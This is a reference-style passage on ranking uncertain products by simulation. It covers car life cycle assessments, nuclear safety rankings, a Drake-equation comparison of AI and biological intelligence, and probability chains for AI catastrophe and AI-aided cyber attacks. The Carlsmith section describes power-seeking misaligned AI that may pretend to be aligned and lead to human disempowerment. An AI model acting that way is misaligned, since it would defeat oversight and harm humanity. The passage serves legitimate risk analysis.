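*Quantified Uncertainties in Comparative Life Cycle Assessment* (Mendoza Beltran, Prado and colleagues, 2018) shows how misleading such tests can be. It compares a battery-electric car, a hydrogen fuel-cell car and a petrol or diesel car on ten kinds of environmental impact, again with 1,000 paired runs. A standard significance test finds a difference in all 30 comparisons, even one where the runs split 54% to 45%. The paper also measures how much each pair's distributions overlap, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical distributions. Three of its results appear below.

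| Impact | Car with the lower impact in most runs | Compared with | Overlap | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acidification | battery | combustion | 0.88 | 54% |
| Ionizing radiation | hydrogen | combustion | 0.79 | 100% |
| Photochemical oxidation (smog) | hydrogen | battery | 0.63 | 83% |

For ionizing radiation, the two curves largely coincide, yet the hydrogen car has the lower impact in every run. With separate draws, an overlap of 0.79 would give it the lower impact in only about 65% of runs, if both curves were lognormal with equal spreads. For smog, the curves overlap less, but the order is less certain. Overlap is therefore a poor guide to ranking products that share inputs, and Mendoza Beltran and colleagues warn that ignoring common uncertainties can lead to wrong recommendations.

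Counting runs is now a common way to make these comparisons. *A life cycle assessment of reprocessing face masks during the Covid-19 pandemic* uses 10,000 runs to compare reprocessed masks with disposable ones, because the inputs partly overlap. *Environmental impacts of restructuring the EU’s natural gas supply and consumption* does the same with 1,000 runs for gas-supply scenarios. Researchers agree less on how large a majority is enough. *Rigid Plastic‐Free Fibreboards Made from “Hairy” Cellulose Fibres* repeats a suggestion that one product should do better in at least 90% of runs. By that standard, the worked example's 89% is not quite enough to draw a conclusion.

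The share of runs in which one product is larger also doesn't show how much larger it is, so Mendoza Beltran and colleagues recommend requiring a minimum difference. In the worked example, A is at least twice B in 76% of runs, and B is at least twice A in 4%. If differences smaller than a factor of two don't matter, the remaining 20% are effectively ties. These figures are more informative than the 89% alone and need no extra simulation.

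It is less clear how much the pairing matters in practice. Pairing can be slow, since 1,000 full runs of a large database took about a day on a personal computer. Qin and Suh (2018), in *Does the use of pre-calculated uncertainty values change the conclusions*, therefore tested a shortcut that draws each product's total from a ready-made distribution and ignores what the two products share. They compared 10,000 random pairs of processes and called a comparison conclusive if one process was lower in at least 90% of runs. The shortcut changed a conclusive result to an inconclusive one, or vice versa, in 5.3% of pairs, but it never reversed a result. When they compared only processes that generate electricity, the figure rose to 10.5%, again with no reversals.

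The lognormal formula predicts the absence of reversals. The rate of change is probably low because two processes picked at random often differ so much that some extra spread makes no difference. Rival products with the same purpose are closer together and share more of their inputs, as the electricity result suggests. Chains that share a factor uncertain by many orders of magnitude are a more extreme case, and the fall from 89% to 60% in the worked example is a better guide to them than the 5.3%.

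Qin and Suh also object that two products with the same database entry may not use the same input. An entry for a material can be an average over many factories, and the two products may use material from different factories, in which case separate draws for each product would be closer to the truth. Henriksson and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion in a similar case. Emissions from making aluminium can differ by two orders of magnitude between countries, and the metal's origin is often impossible to trace, so they suggest using one global average for every product that contains it.

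Which position is right depends on the question. A buyer who wants to know which design is better in general should ignore the origin of the metal, and a common draw removes its effect from the comparison. But if the buyer is choosing between two particular items, one may contain Icelandic aluminium and the other Chinese, and a common draw would hide what could be the largest difference between them. In any chain, a common draw is appropriate for a factor if learning its value in one case would settle its value in the other.

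### Ranking components in nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers rank the parts of a plant to decide which ones need the most testing and maintenance. Their risk models multiply the frequency of an initiating event, such as a burst pipe, by the probabilities of the failures that would turn it into core damage, and add up the combinations. Because the probabilities are uncertain, the ranks are too. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects operators to check that uncertain data don't affect how they classify components.

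Borgonovo (2008) credits Modarres and Agarwal with the first systematic method, in 1996. Borgonovo's *Epistemic Uncertainty in the Ranking and Categorization of Probabilistic Safety Assessment Model Elements* works through a full example, a large loss of coolant at the Advanced Test Reactor, a research reactor in Idaho. The model has 44 basic events, such as a pump failing to start, but only 31 parameters, because identical components share them. Each uncertain quantity is lognormal, with a 95th percentile ten times its median (a spread of 0.61). Borgonovo uses 4,096 runs to calculate the probability that each event is more important than each of the others.

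The Fussell-Vesely measure of an event's importance is the fraction of the total risk that comes from combinations involving that event. In any one run, the total risk is the same for every event, so it cancels when two events are compared. The events' own probabilities don't cancel, so the ranking is uncertain. The event with the highest point estimate had a 28% to 46% chance of ranking below each of six others. By the formula, if two events each have one unshared probability with a spread of 0.61, their combined spread is 0.86, and their medians would have to differ by a factor of 13 for the order to hold in 90% of runs. The two events in one pair were practically tied, with the higher point estimate belonging to the event that ranked higher in slightly less than half the runs.

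Another measure, the risk achievement worth, is how many times larger the risk would be if the event had already happened. By this measure, the top-ranked events stayed at the top in every run, and the bottom-ranked ones never rose. Only events in the middle changed order, with some pairs reversing in about 30% of runs. Assuming that an event has happened replaces its uncertain probability with 1, which removes much of the uncertainty from the comparison. The system's structure also matters, because when any one of several failures is enough to disable a system, all of them have the same risk achievement worth, whatever their probabilities.

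The reactor also provides a real case in which the mean and the majority of runs put an event in different safety categories. An event reaches the top category if it passes a threshold on both measures, and the Fussell-Vesely threshold is 0.05. One event has a point estimate of 0.062, and its mean also puts it in the top category. But its value is below 0.05 in 73% of runs, which would put it one category lower. The mean seems the better guide here, because extra maintenance is a precaution against the minority of cases in which the component contributes more to the risk than expected.

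## A published ranking: artificial and biological intelligence in the galaxy

Analysts of products and power plants have measurements for many of their factors. De Visscher attempts a similar ranking with the Drake equation, where most of the factors are guesses, to determine whether intelligence in the Milky Way, or in the observable universe, is more likely to be artificial or biological. De Visscher concludes that artificial intelligence is far more likely "in all cases investigated".

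The *International Journal of Astrobiology* published De Visscher's paper online in June 2020. The journal's page for the paper lists only three citations, and nobody appears to have published a reply. *SETI in 2020* (Wright, 2021), a review of the year's work, summarizes the paper in one sentence as arguing that artificial intelligences should outnumber biological ones in the galaxy. The figures in De Visscher's paper show this in only one of its three main scenarios.

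### Two linked equations

De Visscher runs the equation once for each kind of intelligence:

N(bio) = R∗ × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc,b × L(bio)

N(AI) = R∗ × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc,AI × L(AI)

The first five factors are the same in both products. Four of them keep the log-uniform ranges of Sandberg and colleagues. For the other, fl, De Visscher keeps their formula but reduces the standard deviation of r, the expected number of origins of life per planet, from 50 orders of magnitude to about 3.3, which gives fl a median of 0.13. De Visscher's reason is the practical one that nobody could test a claim that life is so rare it needs a universe far larger than the visible one.

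The chains differ in their last two factors. Here fc,b is the probability that an intelligent species learns to communicate across interstellar space, and fc,AI is the probability that it builds an AI that can do so. De Visscher treats AI as a second filter, as hard to pass as the first, so that

fc,AI = fc,b².

If one intelligent species in ten achieves interstellar communication, one in a hundred produces an AI that does. Since fc,b is log-uniform from 0.01 to 1, fc,AI should be log-uniform from 0.0001 to 1.

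A longer lifetime could make up for this extra filter, and the three scenarios differ only in the lifetimes.

| Scenario | Median L, biological | Median L, AI |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | 1,000 years | 1 million years |
| Long-lived biology | 1 million years | 1 million years |
| Long-lived AI | 1,000 years | 100 million years |

All the lifetimes have an upper limit of 10 billion years. Those with a median of a million years are log-uniform from 100 years to that limit. The biological lifetimes with a median of 1,000 years have the same limits but cluster near the lower one, because De Visscher thinks biological civilizations have many ways to destroy themselves.

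Each simulation has 100,000 runs, and De Visscher repeated the simulations to check that the results were stable. A kind of intelligence counts as present in the Milky Way if its N exceeds 1, and in the observable universe if its N exceeds 10^−10. De Visscher counts a kind as dominant if it is the only one present, and counts AI as dominant if both are present, however many biological civilizations there are.

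| Scenario | Dominant in the Milky Way: AI | Biology | Neither | Dominant in the universe: AI | Biology | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 48.2% | 15.7% | 36.1% | 99.52% | 0.35% | 0.13% |
| Long-lived biology | 48.0% | 29.1% | 22.9% | 99.52% | 0.43% | 0.05% |
| Long-lived AI | 75.0% | 3.4% | 21.6% | 99.97% | 0.008% | 0.022% |

AI leads in every row, and it also leads when life is extremely rare. De Visscher tested this by lowering the median of fl to about 4 × 10^−18, which leaves the galaxy empty in about 95% of runs and the universe empty in about 70%. AI dominates the galaxy in 3.5% of runs and biology does in 1.5%. For the universe, the figures are 25% and 5%.

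Another test assumes that stellar winds strip the atmospheres from most otherwise habitable planets, and so limits ne to between 0.0001 and 0.01. Both kinds of intelligence become about a hundred times rarer. AI dominates the galaxy in about 25% of runs and biology in about 13%.

These last two tests are weaker evidence of robustness than they seem. Both change a shared factor, which alters how often each kind passes the threshold but can't affect which kind is more numerous. Changing the lifetimes or the two versions of fc can change the ranking, but De Visscher varies only the lifetimes.

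### Which kind is more numerous

The calculations from here to the end of the discussion of ties are this reference's own, based on De Visscher's stated ranges and published results. Dividing one equation by the other removes the five shared factors:

N(AI) / N(bio) = (fc,AI / fc,b) × (L(AI) / L(bio)) = fc,b × L(AI) / L(bio).

AI is more numerous only if it lasts more than 1/fc,b times as long as biological intelligence. If fc,b is 0.1, for example, AI has to last more than ten times as long.

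The paper does not state whether each run used separate draws for the two lifetimes. Suppose it did. On a log scale, lifetimes run from 2 (100 years) to 10 (10 billion years), a length of 8. Let a be how far up this scale the AI lifetime falls, from 0 to 1, and let b be the same for the biological lifetime. Write fc,b as 10^(−2v), where v is uniform from 0 to 1. The logarithm of the ratio is then 8a − 8b − 2v, so AI is more numerous when

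a > b + v/4.

In the first two scenarios a is uniform, so for given values of b and v the chance that AI is more numerous is 1 − b − v/4, or zero if that is negative. In the base case, b is distributed as the cube of a uniform number, with a median of 1/8, which corresponds to 1,000 years, and a mean of 1/4. The mean of v/4 is 1/8. The overall chance is therefore about 1 − 1/4 − 1/8, or 62.5%. Replacing the negative values with zero raises it to 63%.

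When biology has the same lifetime distribution as AI, b is uniform with mean 1/2, and the same steps give 37.5%, or 39% after the correction. When AI is long-lived, a numerical calculation gives 84%. Ranking by number therefore gives opposite orders in the first two scenarios, although the published tables put AI first in both.

The result also depends on how the lifetimes are paired. If both kinds have the same lifetime in each run, the ratio is fc,b, which can't exceed 1, so AI is never more numerous. In the base case, the lifetimes have different distributions, so they can't be equal in every run, but they can rise and fall together. If each run takes both lifetimes from the same percentile of their distributions, AI is more numerous in 80% of runs instead of 63%.

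The published results suggest that De Visscher drew the lifetimes of biological and AI civilizations separately. With long-lived biology, biological civilizations fall below the galactic threshold in about 30% of runs. If both kinds had the same lifetime in each run, AI could never be present without biology, so the share of runs with neither would also be about 30%. De Visscher reports 22.9%, which is what separate draws produce.

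Drawing the two lifetimes separately may be unrealistic, because they could have common causes. *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024) suggests that AI could destroy civilizations before they settle other planets, which would leave them detectable for only 100 to 200 years. If the AI dies out with its makers, both lifetimes are short and AI remains the rarer kind of intelligence, but if it survives for a billion years, the same catastrophe makes AI far more numerous than biological intelligence.

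### A mismatch in the published figures

De Visscher's percentiles don't fit the stated range for fc,AI. When both kinds of intelligence have the same lifetime distribution, the extra filter should make the biological median of N about ten times the AI median, and the ratio should be much smaller at the 99th percentile. The published ratio is about a hundred throughout.

| | N, biological (long-lived biology) | N, AI | Ratio |
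|---|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile | 1.10 × 10^−7 | 1.04 × 10^−9 | 106 |
| Median | 68.3 | 0.679 | 101 |
| 99th percentile | 2.51 × 10^8 | 2.52 × 10^6 | 100 |

De Visscher reports the AI percentiles for the base case, but AI has the same distribution in both scenarios. The gap would be a constant hundred if fc,AI ran from 0.0001 to 0.01 instead of from 0.0001 to 1. With the narrower range, AI would be more numerous in about 51% of runs in the base case, 28% with long-lived biology and 78% with long-lived AI.

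Correcting this probable error would strengthen De Visscher's conclusion. With the stated range, AI would pass the galactic threshold in about 59% of runs in the first two scenarios, instead of the published 48%.

In the published base-case figures, the ranking of the two kinds also depends on the measure. AI has the higher median N, 0.679 against 0.460, but biology's 99th percentile is about 15 times AI's. De Visscher describes the two kinds as roughly equal in number.

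### How the rule for ties decides the order

AI comes first in the published tables because runs with both kinds of intelligence are all counted for AI. De Visscher's results for the galaxy can be separated into runs with only one kind and runs with both if we know how often biological intelligence passes the threshold. A recalculation from the stated biological ranges shows that it passes in about 45% of runs when its median lifetime is 1,000 years and 70% when it is a million years.

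| Scenario | AI only | Both | Biology only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 19% | 29% | 16% | 36% |
| Long-lived biology | 7% | 41% | 29% | 23% |
| Long-lived AI | 33% | 42% | 3% | 22% |

If ties counted for biology instead, biology would lead in all three scenarios, by 45% to 19%, 70% to 7% and 45% to 33%. If ties counted for neither, AI would lead narrowly in the base case, trail by a wide margin when biology is long-lived, and lead by a wide margin when AI is long-lived.

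The rule matters even more for the universe. In the base case, biology's N is 3.15 × 10^−9 at the 1st percentile, about thirty times the threshold of 10^−10, so biology is present in at least 99% of runs. De Visscher counts only 0.35% of runs as biological, so at least 98.6% must contain both kinds. Ties therefore make up nearly all of the 99.52% of runs credited to AI, and AI is alone in less than 1%. If ties went to biology instead, biology would be credited with at least 99% of runs.

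In the test with very rare life, biology is present somewhere in the universe in about a quarter of the runs, but De Visscher credits it with 5%. Most of AI's 25% therefore also comes from ties.

De Visscher defends the rule by arguing that AI would spread much faster than the species that built it. The argument begins with a self-replicating AI sent out to find planets and make them habitable. To preserve itself in case a stellar explosion destroyed one region, the AI would send copies perhaps tens of thousands of light years away, at a large fraction of the speed of light, and then fill in the space between. Biological intelligence would be sparse by comparison, even if it had arisen more often.

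This might justify the rule within one galaxy, for an AI that expands and lasts. But the Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, and a lifetime drawn log-uniformly from 100 years to 10 billion years is shorter than 100,000 years in three eighths of runs. A typical AI in those runs would disappear before it could cross the galaxy, even at the speed of light.

The defence is much weaker for the observable universe. An AI with the median lifetime of a million years could travel at most a million light years, less than half the distance to the Andromeda galaxy. One such AI would be enough to pass the universe threshold, but it would leave almost every other galaxy untouched. De Visscher accepts that the right scale probably lies between a galaxy and the universe, and calls the discussion of how such an AI would behave "speculative at best".

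De Visscher also states the assumption openly in the paper's conclusion, which begins with the condition that AI dominates wherever the two kinds of intelligence coexist and derives AI's lead from it. The abstract mentions only "a limited number of plausible assumptions", which gives little idea of how much depends on this one.

### Primitive and intelligent life

Two years earlier, Lingam and Loeb (2018) had made the cancellation explicit when comparing two other Drake-type products. In *Relative Likelihood of Success in the Searches for Primitive versus Intelligent Extraterrestrial Life*, they asked how many worlds astronomers could expect to find through signs of technology (technosignatures) for every world they find through signs of simple life (biosignatures).

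For biosignatures, they considered the James Webb Space Telescope, which can look for gases that living things produce in the atmospheres of planets passing in front of their stars. They took 30,000 stars within reach and assumed that a fraction 0.2 of them are free of strong flares, that a fraction 0.001 have a suitably aligned planet, and that the telescope would recognize life on an inhabited planet with a probability of 0.1. These numbers multiply to 0.6, so the expected number of detections is 0.6 × fe × fl, where fe is the number of habitable planets per star.

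Deliberate radio or laser signals could reach us from most of the galaxy, so the technological chain starts with 100 billion stars. Lingam and Loeb set fi, which here includes the development of technology, at 0.1. They assumed that a technological species lasts 10,000 of the galaxy's 10 billion years, and that we have a one-in-a-million chance of intercepting a given species' signal. The expected number of detections is then 0.01 × fe × fl.

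Both fe and fl cancel, leaving a ratio of 0.01/0.6, or roughly 0.02. Lingam and Loeb call it a great advantage that they don't need a value for fl. They use the ratio to suggest that if the United States spends about $500 million a year looking for biosignatures, $10 million a year for technosignatures would be in proportion.

The ratio doesn't show that either search is worth the money. As Lingam and Loeb point out, if fl is below about one in 100,000, the telescope's 30,000 stars probably include no inhabited planet, even if every star has a habitable one. Both searches would then probably fail.

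The remaining factors can also reverse the order. Lingam and Loeb let a species settle one new site every 10,000 years, which multiplies its number of sites by 1 + L/10,000. The ratio becomes

0.02 × (fi/0.1) × (L/10,000) × (1 + L/10,000).

With settlement and fi at 0.1, technosignatures become the more likely find once L exceeds about 66,000 years. Without settlement, L must exceed 500,000 years. If fi is only one in 100 million, a value they also consider, L would have to exceed 200 million years even with settlement.

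Ćirković, Vukotić and Stojanović (2019), in *Persistence of Technosignatures*, praised the use of a ratio but rejected the conclusion that biosignatures deserve priority. For long-lived species, the ratio grows with the square of L, so a moderate increase in L can outweigh the initial 0.02. They expect the ages of civilizations to vary by more than 10,000 years, and if settlements establish further settlements, the ratio grows even faster. For example, if L is lognormal with a median of 10,000 years and a spread of one order of magnitude, technosignatures would be more likely to be found than biosignatures in about 21% of runs, even with every other factor fixed.

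Lingam later joined a broader argument that the order is open. Wright, Haqq-Misra and colleagues (2022), in *The Case for Technosignatures*, compare the number of planets in the galaxy that have detectable signatures of each kind. Their ratio is

N(tech) / N(bio) = ft × L(tech) / L(bio),

where ft is the fraction of living planets that develop detectable technology. Earth's history suggests a tiny ratio, since its life is about 4 billion years old and its detectable technology at most a few thousand. But the formula assumes that technology stays on the planet where it arose and disappears when life there does. In our own solar system, one planet has obvious biosignatures, while four have working transmitters on or around them. If technology spread throughout the galaxy, Wright and colleagues estimate that the formula could understate N(tech) by a factor of up to 10 billion. *The Search for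 Technosignatures* (2026) still makes this argument, noting that one world can produce many technologies.

Spreading is also an unstated factor in De Visscher's comparison. The rule for ties treats AI as if it multiplied without limit and biological civilizations as if they did not spread at all. Including the multiplier in the AI chain would show how much AI must spread for the conclusion to hold. With long-lived biology and the stated ranges, the median of N(AI)/N(bio) is one tenth, so AI would be more numerous in half the runs if each AI occupied ten sites and biological civilizations did not spread. With the narrower range that the published percentiles imply, each AI would have to occupy a hundred sites.

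## The probability of an AI catastrophe as a product of steps

De Visscher's two products estimate how many civilizations of each kind exist. An AI catastrophe would be a single event, so every factor in its product is a probability, and uncertainty about those factors has a different effect.

### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known chain for an AI catastrophe is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which Joseph Carlsmith wrote in 2021 at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization. It concerns what Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These AI systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy, hacking or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people. An APS system is misaligned if flaws in its objectives would lead it to seek power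 in ways nobody intended. An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had.

Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

| By 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
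| 3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 65% for feasibility is Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, and he invites readers to substitute theirs. The product is 7.9% if a reader takes the first step as certain, and 9.9% if they take the first two as certain.

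Two steps have the lowest probability, 40%. The first concerns the difficulty of building systems that don't seek power. Carlsmith thinks it would be very hard to build one that would never do so, but developers need only a system that doesn't seek power in the circumstances it actually meets. Training might remove much of the tendency, and tests would probably expose many faulty systems before anyone deployed them. But a system might pretend to be aligned, or a company might knowingly take the risk because the system was profitable. The other 40% is the probability that the harm would grow from $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, to the loss of all human control. Governments and companies would have strong reasons to respond, but damage on that scale would be a sign that they were already coping badly.

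Carlsmith checked the 5% in several ways. A version with only three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, gives 4.6%, though he admits he was already used to thinking in terms of six steps. Low values for every step give about 1%, and high values about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the steps. Small increases in several of the six factors can double their product. For example, raising both 65% factors to 75%, the 80% factor to 92% and both 40% factors to 46% gives 10.4%.

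Open Philanthropy also asked other researchers to review the argument and give their own probabilities. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, a 2023 article that collects their answers, reports a median result of 9.15% and dramatic differences between reviewers. A few reviewers were reluctant to use the six steps.

### Why the Fermi result doesn't carry over

A product of six uncertain probabilities resembles the Drake equation, and a 2022 essay treated it the same way. The essayist surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk about a modified version of Carlsmith's chain, which assumed that advanced AI would be invented and excluded catastrophes that people deliberately use AI to cause. The essayist then simulated 5,000 chains by picking one answer at random for each step, as Sandberg and colleagues had done with published values for the Drake equation. About half of these chains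 gave a risk below 3%, and the essay's headline figure was 1.6%.

That figure is a geometric mean of odds. To find it, one converts each probability p to odds of p/(1 − p), takes the geometric mean of the odds, and converts that mean back to a probability. The ordinary mean of the same 5,000 chains was about 9.6%. Multiplying together the ordinary mean answer for each of the six steps gives 9.7% without any simulation. So the uncertainty did not reduce the mean risk, and the low headline figure came from the choice of average.

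The same effect appears if each of six steps has a probability of either 0.3 or 0.9, decided by a separate coin flip. Each step's mean probability is 0.6, so the mean of the product is 0.6^6, or 4.7%, the same as if every step were known to be 0.6. But the median is only 2.0%, and about two thirds of the possible outcomes are below the mean. A few are far above it, up to 53% when all six probabilities are 0.9, and these keep the mean at 4.7%.

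Whether the fall in the median matters depends on the question. The chance of an empty galaxy is the average of e^(−N) over the possible values of N. This function falls steeply near zero and then flattens out, so spreading N out around the same mean raises that chance. If N is certainly 1, the chance of an empty galaxy is about 37%. If N has a 90% chance of being 0 and a 10% chance of being 10, its mean is still 1, but the chance of an empty galaxy is about 90%.

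For a single event, the probability to act on is the mean of its possible values, so the spread around that mean makes no difference. A risk that is equally likely to be 1% or 9% counts the same as one known to be 5%.

Critics of the essay made this point with a coin. Suppose it lands heads either 99% or 1% of the time, with equal chances of each. The geometric mean of the two probabilities is about 10% for heads and about 10% for tails, but the two should add up to 100%. Converting the probabilities to odds before averaging fixes this symmetrical case, giving 50% for each side.

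The geometric mean of odds fails in another of the critics' examples. One coin is fair, and another lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, again with equal chances. A player wins $80 if both land heads and loses $20 otherwise. The chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, which averages 25%, so the bet has an expected gain of $5. The geometric mean of odds gives a 9% chance of winning, which implies an expected loss of $11.

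The geometric mean of odds can be a sensible way to combine several forecasters' estimates of one probability. But the essayist presented the synthetic chains as worlds we might be living in, and the ordinary mean is the right average for those. The geometric mean of odds also depends heavily on extreme answers. It rose from 1.6% to about 7% when the essayist dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question.

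Another weakness of the simulation was that it mixed different people's answers. Suppose one person answers 10% for all six steps and another answers 99%. Multiplying each person's answers gives one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. Picking each step at random from either person gives a mean of only 2.6%. When the essayist kept each respondent's answers together, the ordinary mean rose from 9.6% to 17.3%, and the geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6% to 2.3%. Missing answers may explain part of the difference, but much of it probably reflects people who gave high or low probabilities throughout.

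The essayist replied that the distribution still matters because it can show what is worth investigating. The essayist gave the example of a neighbourhood where houses wired by one electrician have a 50% chance of catching fire each year and all the others have a 1% chance, so the average risk is 10%. Suppose a fire costs $100,000, and $15,000 of rewiring would cut the risk to 1%. Over one year, an owner who knows only the average should not rewire, because it would prevent only $9,000 of expected damage. An owner who learns that the bad electrician wired the house should rewire. Finding out who wired the house is worth about $6,200 on average, but it would be worth nothing if every house had the same 10% risk.

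That is a good defence of looking at distributions, but it requires a question that somebody can answer, such as who did the wiring. Anyone can split a 10% risk on paper into equal chances of a 9% risk and an 11% risk, or of a 1% risk and a 19% risk. Disagreement among survey respondents doesn't show which split matches facts that research could uncover. The essayist's main candidate for an answerable question was whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take power, because the answers helped separate the low-risk chains from the high-risk ones.

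### Ranking single events by their means

If the factors are independent, the probability of a single event is the product of their means. How uncertain each factor is around its mean therefore doesn't affect which of two events is more probable. The mean of any factor the events share cancels, so one can rank them by multiplying the means of their unshared factors, without a simulation. The order can change if a factor's mean changes or if factors tend to be high or low together.

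Applying the rule takes care when an event has many chances to happen. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance of occurring each year. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one is 39.5%. Now suppose instead that there is a 90% chance that the yearly risk is zero and a 10% chance that it is 10%. The mean yearly risk is still 1%, but the chance of a catastrophe within 50 years is only 9.9%, because it cannot exceed the 10% chance that there is any risk at all. Two rival outcomes with the same mean yearly risk can therefore differ fourfold in probability over 50 years. Carlsmith's chain avoids this problem because each of its probabilities covers the whole period to 2070.

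### A model of the experts' disagreement

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* turns Carlsmith's chain into an interactive model in Analytica, Lumina's modelling software. Users can enter their own six probabilities or select those of Carlsmith or any reviewer. They can also give some reviewers more weight than others, and weigh the chain against more general arguments, such as the poor record of past predictions of disaster.

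To represent disagreement, the model replaces each probability with a logit-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the odds follows a bell curve. Its median can be the reviewers' median answer or one person's answer, and its variance matches the spread of the reviewers' answers in log-odds. Unlike a lognormal distribution, it can't produce probabilities above 1.

The fitted distribution implies that about 10% of experts would put the risk of catastrophe above 17%, about 5% would put it above 27%, and half would put it below 1%. Yet the reviewers' own median was 9.15%. The mismatch probably arises because the model draws the six steps independently. It combines one reviewer's low answer with another's high one, which lowers the median of the product, as it did with the six coins.

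The modellers also started from Carlsmith's own answers and gradually widened all six distributions. The median risk fell from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean barely changed. They conclude that the reduction in risk is an illusion, because the probability of a catastrophe is the mean of the risk distribution.

The mean fell slightly because the model keeps each step's median fixed instead of its mean. Widening a logit-normal distribution around a fixed median pulls its mean towards 50%. This lowers the mean for the four steps that Carlsmith put above 50% and raises it for the two at 40%. If the distributions became extremely wide, every step would have a mean near 50%, and the product of the six would be about one in 64. The width of the distributions can therefore affect a ranking when people state medians and the analyst adds the uncertainty afterwards.

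Another sign of the illusion is that the effect reverses when the steps are conditions for safety. Suppose that avoiding catastrophe requires six safeguards to hold, and that six coin flips again set their probabilities at 0.3 or 0.9. The median chance of safety is 2.0%, compared with 4.7% if every safeguard is known to have a probability of 0.6. The uncertainty now raises the median probability of catastrophe from 95.3% to 98.0%, while the mean stays at 95.3%.

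For decisions, the modellers suggest reducing the distribution to its mean. Its width still indicates how far new information could change someone's estimate.

### How newer risk models combine estimates

Carlsmith and his reviewers had to judge events without precedent. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a method that starts from harms already on record and estimates how much AI adds to them. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to nine kinds of cyber attack. For each kind, they calculate

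expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success.

The method has six steps:

1. The team chooses scenarios. Their lists of attackers, targets and types of attack allow 560 combinations, from which they selected nine, including phishing by amateurs and espionage by states.
2. They break a successful attack into the tactics it requires, such as gaining access to a network and running malicious code. Each tactic's probability assumes that the previous one succeeded, so the probabilities multiply. Where either of two independent techniques would be enough, the combined probability is P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B).
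3. They estimate every factor for a world in which AI gives attackers negligible help, using incident records and a specialist's review. In a small test of these reviews, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one specialist, who objected to all three.
4. They choose a benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, to represent what an AI can do. They use Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-competition tasks, and BountyBench, which is based on 40 real software vulnerabilities.
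5. They ask experts what each factor would be if attackers had an AI that could solve a particular task and all easier ones, but usually failed at harder ones. Experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. They then discuss their answers and estimate again.
6. They fit a distribution to each answer and run a Monte Carlo simulation. Each run picks one expert at random, draws every factor from that expert's distributions, and calculates the damage.

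Drawing every factor in a run from the same expert avoids the mixing that affected the 2022 essay. An expert's belief that AI will help attackers a great deal at every stage then carries through the whole run. If the factors are independent within each expert's answers, the overall mean can be found by multiplying the means of each expert's factors and averaging the products across experts. Only the percentiles require a simulation.

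The spread of the results reflects uncertainty about the factors but excludes chance variation in actual outcomes. An analysis might give 90% confidence that expected annual damage exceeds $1 billion, but actual damage in a given year could still be much lower or higher.

The table shows the calculation with invented numbers.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
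| Attackers | 50 | 60 | 1.20 | 22% |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 4 | 5 | 1.25 | 27% |
| Probability of success | 0.05 | 0.07 | 1.40 | 40% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $220,000 | 1.10 | 11% |
| Expected annual damage | $2 million | $4.62 million | 2.31 | 100% |

No factor rises by more than 40%, but the damage more than doubles. The last column uses Murray and colleagues' method to divide this increase among the factors. They take the logarithm of each ratio, so that the contributions add up, and express it as a share of the total.

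### What the cyber models found

The team approached 43 human experts, nine of whom estimated the factors for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. That scenario alone required 50 sets of estimates from each expert. To cover all nine scenarios, the team used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to generate estimates in the roles of five different security specialists.

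In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. Amateur phishing showed the largest proportional increase. The estimates rose further for an AI able to solve all the benchmark tasks. The main factor behind the increase differed between scenarios, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker.

In the other two scenarios, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies, the estimated damage fell. Murray and colleagues attribute this to the language model's prediction that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and to its ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than those in the original estimates without AI.

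The narrower ranges matter because of how the method turns a best guess into a mean. For quantities such as damage, it uses a PERT distribution, whose mean is

(a + 4m + b)/6,

where a and b are the lower and upper limits and m is the best guess. Suppose the best guess is $1 million and the limits are $0.1 million and $10 million. The mean is $2.35 million. If an estimator keeps the same best guess but narrows the limits to $0.5 million and $1.5 million, the mean falls to $1 million. Expected damage has more than halved, although nobody has changed their view of the most likely value. Part of the apparent benefit of AI in these scenarios may therefore come from how the language model stated its uncertainty.

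The same effect could reverse a ranking of two catastrophes. If experts give similar best guesses for both but a much higher upper limit for one, that one will have the larger mean. The width of the uncertainty stops mattering only once the means are known, and a best guess is usually not a mean.

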